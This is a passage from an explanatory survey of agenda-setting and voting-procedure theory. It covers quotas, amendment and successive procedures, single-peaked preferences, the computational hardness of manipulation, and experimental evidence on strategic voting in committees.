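| y, z, x | y | y | y | y | x |
| z, x, y | z | z | z | y | y |
| z, y, x | z | z | y | y | x |

The setter can obtain any of the three alternatives with a quota of one, three or five, but only y or z with a quota of two or four.

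Under simple majority, a setter who wants x faces the problem that y beats it. She puts z last, because x can defeat z but y can't. This works only if x reaches the quota against z and y falls short of it. With a quota of two, y also has enough votes to defeat z. With a quota of four, neither x nor y can defeat z. With a quota of five, the setter can simply put x last, because y's four votes are too few to defeat it.

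A legislature with these preferences could therefore narrow the setter's choice by requiring four votes instead of three. But if three of its five members preferred the same alternative to all the others, the change would give the setter power she didn't have before. The legislature usually has to fix its quota before it knows which case it will face.

The successive procedure gives the setter at least as much choice as the amendment procedure at every quota. In the example with a quota of two, she can obtain x under the successive procedure by using the order x, z, y, but she can't obtain it under the amendment procedure. If the voters reject x, the result is z, and three of them prefer x to z, so x passes. With a quota of four, both procedures limit her to y and z.

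Under the amendment procedure, a unanimity rule gives the setter the widest choice. She can obtain any alternative that is not Pareto-dominated if she puts it last. Legislatures require large majorities to protect existing law, but the setter in the theorem can give that protection to any alternative because she chooses what comes last. If the status quo has to come last, a unanimity rule leads either to the status quo or to something that everyone prefers to it. A high quota is therefore much safer when the rules also fix what comes last.

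### How much depends on the tie convention

Barberà and Gerber also consider the opposite convention, under which the later alternative wins only if it reaches the quota. If everyone votes, this is the same as changing the quota. With five voters, requiring two votes for the later alternative to win is the same as requiring four for the earlier one.

A quota of q under one convention works like a quota of n + 1 − q under the other. Simple majority is the same under both, so it still protects the voters in the largest number of cases. The successive procedure also remains at least as open to manipulation by the agenda setter as the amendment procedure.

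The effect of a higher or lower quota depends on the convention, however. In the successive procedure, lowering the quota below a simple majority never narrows the setter's choice under the first convention, while raising it above a simple majority may widen or narrow it. Under the opposite convention, raising the quota never narrows her choice, while lowering it has no consistent effect. Anyone proposing a new quota therefore has to say which side must reach it.

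### Single-peaked preferences

The European custom of voting on extreme proposals first can help protect the result if the proposals lie on a line and voters' preferences are single-peaked. A voter has single-peaked preferences if, on each side of her favourite proposal, she likes proposals less the further they are from it. She may rank proposals on opposite sides of her favourite in any order relative to each other.

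Suppose a committee has to choose a low, medium or high budget. If preferences are single-peaked, a member whose favourite is medium may rank either of the others second, but a member whose favourite is low or high must rank medium second. This allows four of the six possible rankings and excludes the two that put medium last.

Black proved that the median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner, so voters who look ahead and know the majority relation need no ordering rule. But members often don't know how their colleagues rank the proposals. In *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, Kleiner and Moldovanu (2017) assume that each voter knows only her own ranking, and ask which procedures let her vote sincerely without guessing her colleagues' rankings.

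### Why the extremes should come first

Suppose three members use the amendment procedure to choose a budget. Member A's favourite is the low budget, B's is the medium one and C's is the high one. Only B knows B's second choice.

If the first vote is between low and medium, C may be tempted to vote for low, her last choice. This would eliminate medium and leave a final vote between low and high, which B would decide.

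| Order | B's second choice | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if C votes for low first |
|---|---|---|---|
| low or medium, then high | high | medium | high |
| low or medium, then high | low | medium | low |
| low or high, then medium | high | medium | medium |
| low or high, then medium | low | medium | medium |

Under the first order, C's best vote depends on something she doesn't know. If she guesses correctly, she gets her favourite budget instead of her second choice, but if she guesses wrong, she gets her last choice. Under the second order, the medium budget is still available at the end whatever she does, and it beats either of the others, so she has nothing to gain from voting strategically.

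Kleiner and Moldovanu show that the gamble can be rational. Suppose all four single-peaked rankings are equally likely, and each voter values her second choice at most half as much as her first, counting her last choice as zero. Then the first order has an equilibrium in which members who most want a high budget begin by voting for a low one, and everyone else votes sincerely. If the three members have different favourites, medium loses the first vote even though it is the Condorcet winner.

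### Two conditions for sincere voting

Kleiner and Moldovanu identify two conditions that together make sincere voting safe. The first, convexity, requires the alternatives on each side of a vote to form an unbroken stretch of the line, as in Horan's convex agendas. A vote between low and medium, with high still to come, breaks this condition because a vote for low leads to either low or high, skipping medium.

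The other condition, monotonicity, is that moving further towards one end of the line never requires fewer votes than a less extreme move in that direction. A simple majority at every stage meets this condition.

If both conditions hold, no voter can gain by voting insincerely as long as the others vote sincerely, whatever their rankings are. The same is true of groups, such as a party whose members plan their votes together, provided that nobody randomises. Under simple majority, the Condorcet winner always wins.

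The reasoning is simplest when the two sides of a vote share no alternatives. Suppose a voter's favourite is on the left side. Let k be the rightmost alternative on that side, so she prefers k to everything on the right side. Her vote matters only if the left side is exactly one vote short of its quota without her. All the other voters whose favourite is k or further left are already voting left, so they too are one vote short of that quota.

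If she votes left, voting continues among the alternatives on that side. Moving away from k then takes at least as many votes as before, and the others don't have enough votes without her. She can therefore guarantee k, which she prefers to anything she could have got by voting right. Voting sincerely in the later stages may get her something even better.

This reasoning can fail when quotas are unequal. Suppose the committee uses the successive procedure and votes on low first, and that low needs two votes while medium needs all three. If everyone votes sincerely, low gets only A's vote. Medium then fails because C votes against it, and high wins. If B ranks high last, she would have done better to approve low. With the quotas reversed, she can safely reject low because her vote matters only if both of the others want low, and they will then support medium over high.

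Sincere voting is still not a dominant strategy. Suppose both stages use simple majority and B ranks high last. A second member approves low but would vote for high over medium if low failed, which is inconsistent with single-peaked preferences. If the third member always votes for the higher side, B has to approve low to avoid high. The guarantee therefore depends on the others voting sensibly, though B doesn't need to know their preferences.

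### What this means for the two procedures

Under the successive procedure, convexity means voting each time on one of the two extremes that remain. With four alternatives numbered along the line, the orders 1-2-3-4, 4-3-2-1 and 1-4-2-3 all qualify, as do five others of the 24 possible orders. The chair can choose any of these eight without affecting the result if every stage uses simple majority and members vote sincerely.

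Under the amendment procedure, each vote must be between the two most extreme remaining alternatives. With five alternatives, ordered 1 to 5, members first vote between 1 and 5. If 1 wins, it faces 4 next, and if 5 wins, it faces 2. The second pairing depends on the first result, so the chair can't announce the full list of pairings in advance.

Kleiner and Moldovanu (2022) show in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees* that no fixed amendment order can meet the condition if four or more alternatives lie on a line. With three alternatives, a fixed order works only if the middle one comes last. This is a problem for legislatures that always put existing law last. If a bill and its amendment would both change the law in the same direction, the status quo is at one end of the line, and the first vote is between the middle alternative and the other end.

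### When the alternatives do not fit on a line

Some proposals differ in ways that a single scale cannot capture. An abortion law, for instance, may combine a time limit, compulsory counselling and penalties for doctors. In their later work, Kleiner and Moldovanu represent such proposals as a tree of ideas, which is different from a voting tree. Links join closely related proposals, and exactly one path connects any two proposals. A voter's preferences are single-peaked on the tree of ideas if she likes proposals less the further they are from her favourite along any path.

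In a simple case, a compromise c is linked to three rival proposals, a, b and d, which are not linked to each other. Everyone whose favourite is one of the rivals ranks c second, so anyone whose favourite is not a prefers c to a, and the same goes for b and d. So c beats every rival unless a majority ranks one of them first, in which case that rival is the Condorcet winner. The three rivals may still form a majority cycle among themselves. Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that preferences of this kind always produce a Condorcet winner, whatever the shape of the tree.

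The ordering rule carries over. Each vote must divide the remaining proposals into two groups, which may overlap, and any two proposals in a group must be connected by a path that stays within that group. The successive procedure meets this condition if members always vote on a proposal at the tip of a branch, and the amendment procedure does if they always compare two such proposals. Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that sincere voting is then an equilibrium under simple majority and leads to the Condorcet winner, again without assumptions about voters' beliefs.

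The case with a compromise and three rivals is the only one in which a fixed amendment order works, provided the compromise, c, comes last. Legislatures that put the status quo last therefore get the full benefit only if the status quo is that compromise, which everyone ranks first or second.

### Choosing quotas for the greatest benefit

The median voter's favourite may be a poor choice if a minority would suffer badly from it. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2017) look for quotas that maximise the voters' total expected benefit. They use the successive procedure, starting at one end of the line, and give each alternative its own quota. The quotas may fall from one alternative to the next but never rise.

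In one of their examples, voters gain a little from their first choice, gain nothing from their second, and lose a great deal from their last. Suppose these values are 1, 0 and −10, and the choices are a low, medium or high budget. If three members want low, two want high, and medium is everyone's second choice, simple majority leads to low, for a total of 3 − 20 = −17. Medium would give a total of zero.

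A better rule requires all five votes to pass low, and then only one vote to choose medium over high. An extreme budget then wins only if all five members want it. No single quota for both votes could achieve this, because a quota below five would sometimes pass low against the wishes of members who want high, and a quota of five for medium would let one member impose high on the rest.

Gershkov and his co-authors show that, when preferences are single-peaked, declining quotas can reproduce every rule that treats voters equally, chooses any alternative that all voters rank first, and never rewards misreporting preferences. These rules, which Moulin described in 1980, add n − 1 imaginary voters with fixed favourites to the n real voters and choose the median favourite of the whole group. The quota for an alternative is n minus the number of imaginary voters whose favourite is that alternative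 or an earlier one.

With five voters, for example, the rule adds four imaginary ones. If two of the imaginary voters want low and two want high, low and medium each need 5 − 2 = 3 votes, a simple majority. Moving imaginary voters between alternatives changes the quotas. With five voters and three alternatives, there are 15 such rules.

To choose among them, Gershkov and colleagues give each voter a type, a number such as income that determines how much she gains from a higher alternative. In the simplest version, the gain from moving up one step increases in proportion to the type. For each alternative except the highest, let c be the type that is indifferent between it and the next one up. The share of votes it needs is

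(average type above c − c) / (average type above c − average type below c).

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and type 30 is indifferent between low and medium. The average type is 65 above that point and 15 below it, so low needs (65 − 30)/(65 − 15), or 70 per cent, of the votes. If exactly 70 per cent of voters are below 30, the expected average type is also 30, so voters as a whole are indifferent between low and medium. If type 60 is indifferent between medium and high, medium needs only 40 per cent. With 11 voters, rounding up gives quotas of eight for low and five for medium.

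This calculation requires more information than the ordering rule does. Whoever sets the quotas has to know how types are distributed and how much each type gains or loses. The formula also assumes that voters' types are independent and that the distribution is regular enough for the quotas to decline.

In a very large electorate with independent types, a single quota equal to the share of voters whose type is below the average does almost as well. If the type is income and incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this quota is about 59 per cent when the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.25, and about two thirds when it is 0.45. If voters' types depend on shared circumstances, such as the state of the economy, a single quota may not be good enough even for a large electorate.

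*Optimal Voting Mechanisms on Generalized Single-Peaked Domains* (Rachidi, 2025) extends the search for the best rule to a much larger class of preferences, where the best rules again consist of yes-or-no votes on groups of alternatives.

Some American states already set quotas that depend on the size of a change. Gershkov and colleagues mention Nebraska, where local governing bodies can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by simple majority. A larger increase, up to 5 per cent, needs three quarters of the votes, and anything above 5 per cent requires a referendum.

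With a quota other than simple majority, the result can depend on which extreme is voted on first, even if the extremes come before the middle options. Suppose two of five members want a low budget, one wants medium and two want high, and every approval takes four votes. If the successive procedure starts with low, both low and medium fail, and high wins. If it starts with high, low wins. A chair who chooses the starting point can choose between the two extremes, whereas medium would win in either order under simple majority.

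The legislature can prevent this by adjusting the quotas to match the direction of voting. Starting with high and requiring two votes for each approval gives the same result as starting with low and requiring four. In their first article, Kleiner and Moldovanu prove more generally that any convex voting tree can produce any of Moulin's rules with suitable quotas.

### Who decides which proposal is extreme?

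If a rule orders proposals by their content, somebody has to judge that content. Kleiner and Moldovanu acknowledge that this judgment can be ambiguous and open to manipulation, and that a rigid procedural rule would prevent this. The Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, tells its members to begin with "the farthest-reaching proposal", measured by distance from the status quo.

That instruction leaves less room for abuse than it might seem to. If the proposals lie on a line, the one furthest from the status quo is always at one end. Members may disagree about whether a large cut goes further than a large increase, but the successive procedure can start with either. The chair only needs to know which proposals lie between which others.

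People have more to dispute when the proposals are arranged in a tree of ideas. Four proposals can form 16 different trees, and eight can form 262,144. Any given successive order meets the convexity condition for six of the 16 trees and for 5,040 of the 262,144. A chair who wants a particular order may therefore be able to find a plausible tree that supports it.

The rule also depends on members seeing the proposals in the same way. In the four-policy example, a chair could claim that the policies lie on a line in the order w, x, y, z and begin the successive procedure with w. This follows the rule of voting on extremes first, but voters who look ahead would approve w even though they all prefer z to w. The example has no Condorcet winner, so the voters' preferences can't be single-peaked on any line or tree.

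One voter with an unusual ranking can be enough to create a cycle and give someone a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose A wants a low budget but would rather have a high one than a medium one, perhaps because she thinks a half-funded project is a waste of money. B ranks the budgets medium, low, high, and C ranks them high, medium, low. Low now beats high, high beats medium, and medium beats low. If the committee compares low with high first, sincere voting leads to medium, A's last choice. She can get high instead by voting for it in the first round.

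### When voters learn from each other

The theorems also assume that each voter knows what she wants. In some committees, members would change their minds if they knew what their colleagues know. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Voting with interdependent values*.

Three central bankers, for example, might be choosing whether to cut, hold or raise interest rates. Each has private evidence that points either to a cut or to a rise. They all want to follow the evidence if it all points the same way, and to hold if it is mixed.

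Under the amendment procedure, the three voters can first choose between a cut and a rise, each voting according to her own evidence. If the count is three to nothing, they choose the winner over holding in the second vote. If it is two to one, they know the evidence is mixed, and they all vote to hold. This works only if the chair announces the count.

Suppose the three-member committee uses the successive procedure and votes on a cut first. If members whose evidence points to a cut vote for it, it passes two to one when the evidence is mixed, and voting stops before members can use what they learn from the count. If those members vote against it, the cut fails even when all three would want one. Voting on an extreme option first therefore no longer guarantees that the Condorcet winner is chosen.

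Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues prove that the amendment procedure succeeds when each member's evidence can take only two values and every vote is between the two most extreme remaining alternatives. If the evidence can also vary in strength, members have a reason to exaggerate it, and no voting procedure can always deliver the alternative that a majority would prefer if everyone shared what they knew.

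## Do hidden preferences or computational difficulty prevent manipulation?

Members who look ahead and setters who choose an order both need to know what majorities prefer. Members may keep their rankings private, and even if everyone knows them, the calculation may be long. Either obstacle might protect a legislature from manipulation without any change to its rules.

### When voters don't know each other's rankings

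In *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988) assumed that members know only the probabilities of one another's preference rankings, not the rankings themselves. Several standard results then fail. In particular, the amendment procedure may fail to select a Condorcet winner, even one that nearly every member ranks first.

Kleiner and Moldovanu found an example in the three-member budget committee. When the first vote is between the low and medium budgets and all four single-peaked rankings are equally likely, the probabilities explain why a member who most wants the high budget may gamble by voting for the low one.

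Suppose C is such a member and values high at 1, medium at v and low at 0. Her first vote matters only if the other two members split. The member who votes for low is equally likely to rank low first or, like C, to rank high first. The member who votes for medium ranks it first and is equally likely to rank low or high second.

- If C votes for low, the final vote is between low and high. High wins if either of the others prefers it to low, which has probability 3/4, so C's expected value is 3/4.
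- If C votes for medium, the final vote is between medium and high. High wins with probability 1/2 and medium wins otherwise, so her expected value is 1/2 + v/2.

Voting for low is therefore better for C if v is less than 1/2. The committee then fails to elect the Condorcet winner whenever its three members have different favourites, which happens with probability 6 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19 per cent. Medium would have won in all these cases if the members had known each other's rankings, but instead low and high each win half of them.

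In this calculation, C draws conclusions about the others by assuming that her vote decides the first round. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, considers it irrational for voters to form beliefs this way. Dropping the assumption makes little difference here. If C instead treats all four rankings as equally likely for both colleagues, high beats low with probability 3/4 and beats medium with probability 7/16, so she votes for low if v is below 5/9 rather than 1/2.

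Lehtinen also gives an example in which a majority's favourite loses. Members vote between x and y, then between the winner and z. Two of the three voters value y at 1, x at 0.9 and z at 0. Everyone believes that x would beat z with probability 0.9 and y would with probability 0.7. For these two voters, a vote for x is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a vote for y only 0.7, so they vote for x, even though y would in fact have beaten z. In a large committee, any number of members who ranked y first would make the same calculation if they held the same beliefs.

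The third voter values x at 1, z at 0.9 and y at 0, so the total benefit is 2.8 from x and 2 from y. By that measure, missing the Condorcet winner was an improvement. In Lehtinen's computer simulations, voters who maximised their expected benefit did better on average than sincere voters under a broad range of assumptions, because strategic votes partly reflect how strongly people feel. The simulations make close contests unusually common, so they measure the effects of strategic voting when it matters but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Voters with badly mistaken beliefs can still hurt both themselves and the group.

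Ordeshook and Palfrey also found that nonbinding votes, such as straw polls, can change the result. In the budget committee example, A wants low, B wants medium and ranks high second, and C wants high. Without a poll, A and C first vote for low, and high then beats it. A would learn from an honest poll of full rankings that low would lose to high, so she would join B in choosing medium. C therefore has a reason to lie and say she prefers low to high. A would then expect low to win the final vote and support it in the first, and C could join B in voting for high at the end.

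A binding vote also reveals something about members' preferences, but with only three alternatives this information doesn't change how they vote, because the next vote is the last and everyone votes sincerely in it. With four or more, members can use what they learn from the first vote, and each has to consider what the others will learn from her own vote.

When voters know each other's preferences and look ahead, the agenda setter can obtain in two votes anything that a longer amendment agenda would give her. Ordeshook and Palfrey also show that this need not hold when preferences are hidden. The limits on her power that rely on two-step reasoning, such as the exclusion of covered alternatives, are then no longer guaranteed.

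### What a setter can do without knowing the preferences

Under the amendment procedure, moving an alternative later in the agenda never hurts it if voters are sincere, and moving it earlier never hurts it if they look ahead and know the majority relation. A setter who wants a particular alternative to win can therefore choose its place without knowing how anyone ranks the options, as long as she knows which kind of voters she faces.

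In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) consider a committee that ranks all the alternatives by voting on pairs in an order chosen by the chair. They prove that a chair who knows nothing about the voters' preferences can do as well as one who knows everything. The chair can do this with insertion sort, which adds alternatives one at a time to a ranking of those already compared. Insertion sort leads to the same outcome as a repeated form of the amendment procedure.

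In the four-policy example, the setter could start with y and z, the two policies she likes least, then add x and finally w, comparing each new policy first with the one ranked highest so far. Sincere voters put y above z, x above y and w above x. After these three votes, the committee's ranking is w, x, y, z, the same as the setter's.

The same approach is less reliable for choosing a single winner. A setter who ranked the policies w, y, x, z would call them in the order z, x, y, w and get y, her second choice. If she had known the voters' preferences, she could have used the order z, y, x, w and got w.

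Between these extremes, a setter may know only how likely each alternative is to beat each other one. Hazon, Dunne and colleagues study this case in *How to Rig Elections and Competitions*. They propose rules of thumb for choosing an order and test them on random data and on tennis and basketball results. Even this limited knowledge can help the setter. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.9 and each of c and d with probability 0.3, and every contest among b, c and d is an independent coin toss. The setter wants a to win, so she puts it last. If b comes third, it meets a with probability 1/2, and a wins with probability 0.60. If b comes first or second, it must win two contests to meet a, and a wins with probability 0.45.

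De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026), in *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, study a setter who never sees the votes. She divides the candidates into two groups, the voters choose a favourite from each group, and the two winners meet in a final. The candidates form a circle, and each voter's ranking starts at a random candidate and runs clockwise.

With 30 candidates, the setter can put the six who come just before her target in the opposite group. Voters whose rankings start with any of those six then like the target best in its own group. The target's expected share of the vote is 7/30, and nobody else in its group can expect more than 2/30. In the other group, the setter uses the same method to favour a candidate whom about 80 per cent of voters like less than the target. With 51 voters, the probability that she could make any of the 30 candidates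 win just by changing the groups is over 91 per cent.

This result has limited bearing on the amendment procedure. The first round is not a series of votes between two options, and the setter knows a great deal because she designed the circular pattern herself. De Santis and colleagues present the pattern as an extreme case, not a realistic electorate. With these rankings and sincere voters, the amendment procedure would be even easier to control. Each candidate beats the next one clockwise unless at least half the voters rank that next one first, so the setter can call the candidates anticlockwise and end with her target. A setter who knows the general pattern of opinion may therefore not need to know anyone's individual ranking.

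An agenda setter who makes proposals one at a time can also learn from the votes. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), all the voters want to raise a policy above the status quo, and each has private evidence about how far to raise it. The setter can use what she learns from a rejection in her next proposal. But a voter whose evidence favours a large increase may gain by voting as if it favoured a small one. This limits what the setter can get, although delay hurts everyone.

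### Which calculations are hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

Finding an order that makes a given alternative win is easy under both procedures if voters are sincere. With n voters and m alternatives, Bredereck and colleagues give methods that need on the order of nm² steps for the successive procedure and nm² + m³ for the amendment procedure. They defend assuming sincerity by pointing out that cautious voters are likely to vote sincerely if the chair doesn't reveal the agenda in advance.

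It is also easy to find out whether a coalition of a given size could make an alternative win by joining a group of sincere voters. Under the successive procedure, the coalition simply ranks its target first. The amendment procedure requires more planning, as in this example with the agenda a, b, c, d:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d
- Voter 2: b, c, a, d
- Voter 3: d, b, c, a

Without a coalition, b wins. Two additional voters who want c can't make c beat b directly, because all three original voters prefer b to c. But they can first help a defeat b, then help c defeat a, and c then beats d. Bredereck and colleagues find such plans by going through the agenda and recording, for each vote, every alternative that the coalition could have made the winner at that point. In this example, two additional voters could make any of the four alternatives win.

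The calculations become harder when rankings are incomplete, for example if some members have said only that they prefer an amended bill to the status quo. Deciding whether an alternative could still win is then NP-hard under both procedures. Deciding whether it is sure to win is also hard under the amendment procedure but easy under the successive procedure.

This difference arises because the successive procedure lets us consider each ballot separately. To see whether an earlier alternative could stop p, we fill the gaps in every ballot as favourably to that alternative as possible and count the voters who rank it above everything later. We then fill the gaps as unfavourably to p as possible and check whether p still passes. Under the amendment procedure, the same ballots decide a chain of contests, so filling a gap to help an alternative in one contest may have the wrong effect in another.

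### Adding and deleting options or voters

A party leader can persuade members to abstain, and a chair may be able to keep a proposal off the agenda. Yang examines how hard it is to change the result by adding or deleting a limited number of voters or alternatives.

Under the amendment procedure, the setter can easily work out which alternatives to delete. For example, if her favourite comes first and voters are sincere, it has to beat every remaining alternative, so she must delete exactly those that beat it. Under the successive procedure, a majority of voters must each rank it above every remaining alternative. Different majorities may require different deletions, and 101 voters can form about 2 × 10²⁹ majorities of 51. Yang proves that choosing deletions under the successive procedure is computationally hard.

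The table below combines these results with those for voters with foresight, including Woeginger's proof that it is hard to determine whether an alternative is in the Banks set. Voters are sincere unless otherwise noted.

| Can one work out whether an alternative … | Amendment | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| wins under some order? | easy | easy |
| wins under some order if voters look ahead? | hard | easy |
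| wins with the help of a coalition of a given size? | easy | easy |
| could still win when rankings are incomplete? | hard | hard |
| is certain to win when rankings are incomplete? | hard | easy |
| wins if the setter adds or deletes a few alternatives? | easy | hard |
| wins if the setter adds or deletes a few voters? | hard | hard |

Neither procedure is harder to manipulate in every respect. Yang also studies h-amendment procedures. In each round, members compare the first remaining alternative with the next h on the agenda. If the first beats all h, members eliminate those h alternatives. Otherwise, they eliminate the first. With h = 1, this is the ordinary amendment procedure. In the full-amendment procedure, h is one less than the number of alternatives, so the winner is the first alternative that beats everything after it.

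Given the same agenda, the full-amendment winner is either the same as the winner under the amendment or successive procedure, or preferred to it by a majority. In the four-policy example, the order y, z, x, w gives w under the amendment procedure but z under the full-amendment procedure, and every voter prefers z to w. The setter can still get w, however, with the order z, y, x, w, in which each policy loses to the next. The same kind of order works for every member of the top cycle. No other alternative can win, because the last member of the top cycle on the agenda beats everything after it. So with sincere voters, the setter can obtain the same set of outcomes as before.

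### Why hardness offers little protection on a short agenda

An NP-hardness proof concerns how the work grows as the number of alternatives or voters increases, but most agendas are short. With four alternatives, a setter can try all 24 orders by hand, and there are only eight ways to delete some, all or none of the three she doesn't want. Even with ten alternatives and voters who look ahead, she can determine whether her favourite belongs to the Banks set by checking only 512 possible chains under it.

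Incomplete rankings are also manageable if members vote in blocs. With five disciplined parties and four alternatives, the parties' rankings can be completed in at most 24⁵, or about eight million, ways, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Bredereck and colleagues prove that, without voting weights, the problems they found hard can be solved in polynomial time if the number of alternatives is fixed. If voters have different weights, some problems stay hard with only three or four alternatives, but the proofs rely on very large weights, and parliamentary parties have at most a few hundred seats.

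*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) makes a similar point about single voters. With three alternatives, a voter who submits a ranking has only five false rankings to try, so finding the best lie can't be computationally hard. The paper also proves that, under any reasonable rule for three alternatives, a random lie by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of succeeding. Worst-case hardness would protect a legislature only if typical cases were hard too, and several earlier studies suggest that they often aren't.

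In the 2015 version of their paper, Bredereck and colleagues argued that most European and Latin parliaments should adopt the amendment procedure, partly because controlling it takes more computation. This reason is weak because the extra computation is too small to deter an agenda setter. With n = 101 voters and m = 4 alternatives, the number of steps rises from nm² = 1,616 to nm² + m³ = 1,680.

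Secrecy seems more promising. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) considers lies that, given what a voter knows, can never leave her worse off and might leave her better off. Under most of the common voting rules the paper studies, finding such a lie becomes computationally hard if the voter lacks even a little information about the other votes, and no such lie exists if she knows nothing about them. But voters may also take risks. In the budget committee, C's vote for low was her best choice on average, even though it could give her the worst result and so doesn't meet this definition.

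### A test on real rankings

Bredereck and colleagues also tested how often a setter would have any choice. They used PrefLib, a public library of rankings that people have given in various settings, and selected the collections with complete rankings and an odd number of voters. For each one, they calculated the share of the other alternatives that a setter could make win by changing the order. They again assumed sincere voting. The averages were:

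| | Amendment | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four alternatives, both versions | 0% | 15.7% |
| Five or more, 2015 version | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Five or more, 2017 journal version | 3.4% | 9.9% |

The 2015 version used 135 collections. The journal version added one with six alternatives, which probably explains the increase from 8.1 to 9.9 per cent. Only 27 of the original collections were larger ones, so the average would rise by about that much if the setter could make three of the five other alternatives win in the new collection. The averages for longer lists therefore depend heavily on a few cases.

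The zero for short lists means that all 108 collections with three or four alternatives had a Condorcet winner. If the voters had looked ahead with full information, that alternative would have won under the successive procedure too, and the 15.7 per cent would also have fallen to zero. So the difference between the two procedures on short lists depends entirely on the assumption that voters vote sincerely.

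Bredereck and colleagues' conclusion that successful agenda control is very rare is too strong for the successive procedure. When a setter has any choice of winner among three or four alternatives, she can make any one of at least a third of the others win. That share averaged 15.7 per cent across the short lists, so she had some choice in between 16 and 47 per cent of them.

None of the data came from parliamentary votes, as the paper acknowledges. In a legislature, opponents of a bill may propose an amendment because it creates a majority cycle, so Condorcet winners could be less common there.

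The same study also measured how many voters a coalition would have to add to change the result. With up to eight alternatives, the smallest successful coalition averaged about 22 per cent of the electorate's size under the amendment procedure and 26 per cent under the successive procedure. With nine or more, it averaged about 39 per cent under both. A few individuals could rarely have changed the result, but many parliamentary parties hold a quarter of the seats. A party already in the chamber may need fewer members than this, because a member who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while an added voter changes it by one.

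## What do experiments and parliamentary records show?

In the 1970s, a large flying club had to decide how many aircraft to keep, and of which types. Earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club would settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting. Two members with opinions about the fleet, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had a chance to shape the agenda and used it to steer the choice. The episode led to the research in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

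The meeting alone can't show how much the agenda mattered, because the members might have chosen the same fleet under a different one. To test this in the laboratory, an experimenter can give similar committees different agendas. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control a group's decision. They did not claim to know how wide that range was or exactly why the agenda had this effect.

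### Committees with known preferences

Experimenters give participants preferences by paying each one an amount that depends on which alternative wins. The alternatives have abstract names so that nobody brings in outside opinions about them. Palfrey (2014) explains in *Experiments in Political Economy* that experiments have an advantage over historical evidence because the experimenter sets both the preferences and the rules, and can therefore make comparisons that isolate the effect of a rule.

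Suppose an experimenter offers three participants these payments:

| | If a wins | If b wins | If c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | $10 | $6 | $0 |
| Participant 2 | $0 | $10 | $6 |
| Participant 3 | $6 | $0 | $10 |

A majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Under the amendment procedure, the alternative that comes last settles the result, but in a way that depends on how people vote:

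| Last alternative | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | c |
| b | b | a |
| c | c | b |

A setter who wants *a* should put it last if the participants vote sincerely, but should put *b* last if they look ahead, because putting *a* last would then give her *c*. If *c* is her worst outcome, she can avoid it by putting *b* last, which gives her either *a* or *b*.

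Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied a fixed agenda of this kind, where a setter who knew how the committee would vote could control the decision. The setter's power therefore depends on how people actually vote, which can't be deduced from theory.

### Do people learn to look ahead?

Theorists often assume that legislators routinely vote strategically, which is known as sophisticated voting. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson found little evidence for this, so they tested it in a series of laboratory experiments with a simplified agenda, reported in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (1988). Their results contradicted the claim that sophisticated voting is ubiquitous.

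Eckel and Holt found that participants began by voting sincerely and that strategic voting became more common as they gained experience. Keeping everyone's preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters held each set of preferences did.

The example with three participants suggests why repetition might help. If b comes last, the first vote is between a and c. Participant 3 would earn $10 from c and $6 from a. If she thinks either would have an even chance against b, she expects $5 if c advances and $3 if a does, so she votes for c. But b then defeats c, and she earns nothing. After a few meetings like this, she has reason to try a, which would beat b and earn her $6.

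Announcing everyone's preferences would give a voter the same information, but she would have to work out the result of each possible final vote and then reason backwards. When the votes are repeated, she can learn from the payments. Eckel and Holt's finding fits this explanation, though people may also have needed time to understand the task.

Wilson (1989), in *Decision Costs and Economic Rationality*, uses his own failed experiments to warn that participants may misunderstand the rules. A participant who does may vote in a way that seems to refute a correct theory or happens to support a false one. She may also mislead the others, who then change their own votes. Wilson recommends testing participants on the instructions before the experiment begins.

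When b comes last in the example, participants 1 and 2 vote the same way whether or not they look ahead, so only participant 3's first vote distinguishes the two theories. If few participants in an experiment have a reason to depart from sincere voting, many could be voting strategically even when 90 per cent of votes fit sincere voting.

These results are hard to apply to legislatures. Members of parliament have far more experience than students in a laboratory, and party leaders can do the calculations for them. But members rarely vote repeatedly on the same alternatives with the same preferences, which was the condition that helped most in Eckel and Holt's committees. They may therefore face each new bill as beginners do, despite their general experience.

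*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which public projects to fund. Different agendas produce a voting cycle and inefficiently high spending. In the discussion that follows, students discover how agenda design and strategic voting can change the outcome. The exercise is for teaching and doesn't measure how often voters would work this out unaided.

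### When members can repay the chair

In the standard model, the setter takes advantage of the voters once and never needs anything from them. In a real committee, members may punish a chair who orders the agenda to suit herself. Fischbacher and Schudy tested this in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, using committees that voted on a series of separate proposals. Members knew all the proposals from the start, and each could pass or fail, so they were not choosing one alternative from several.

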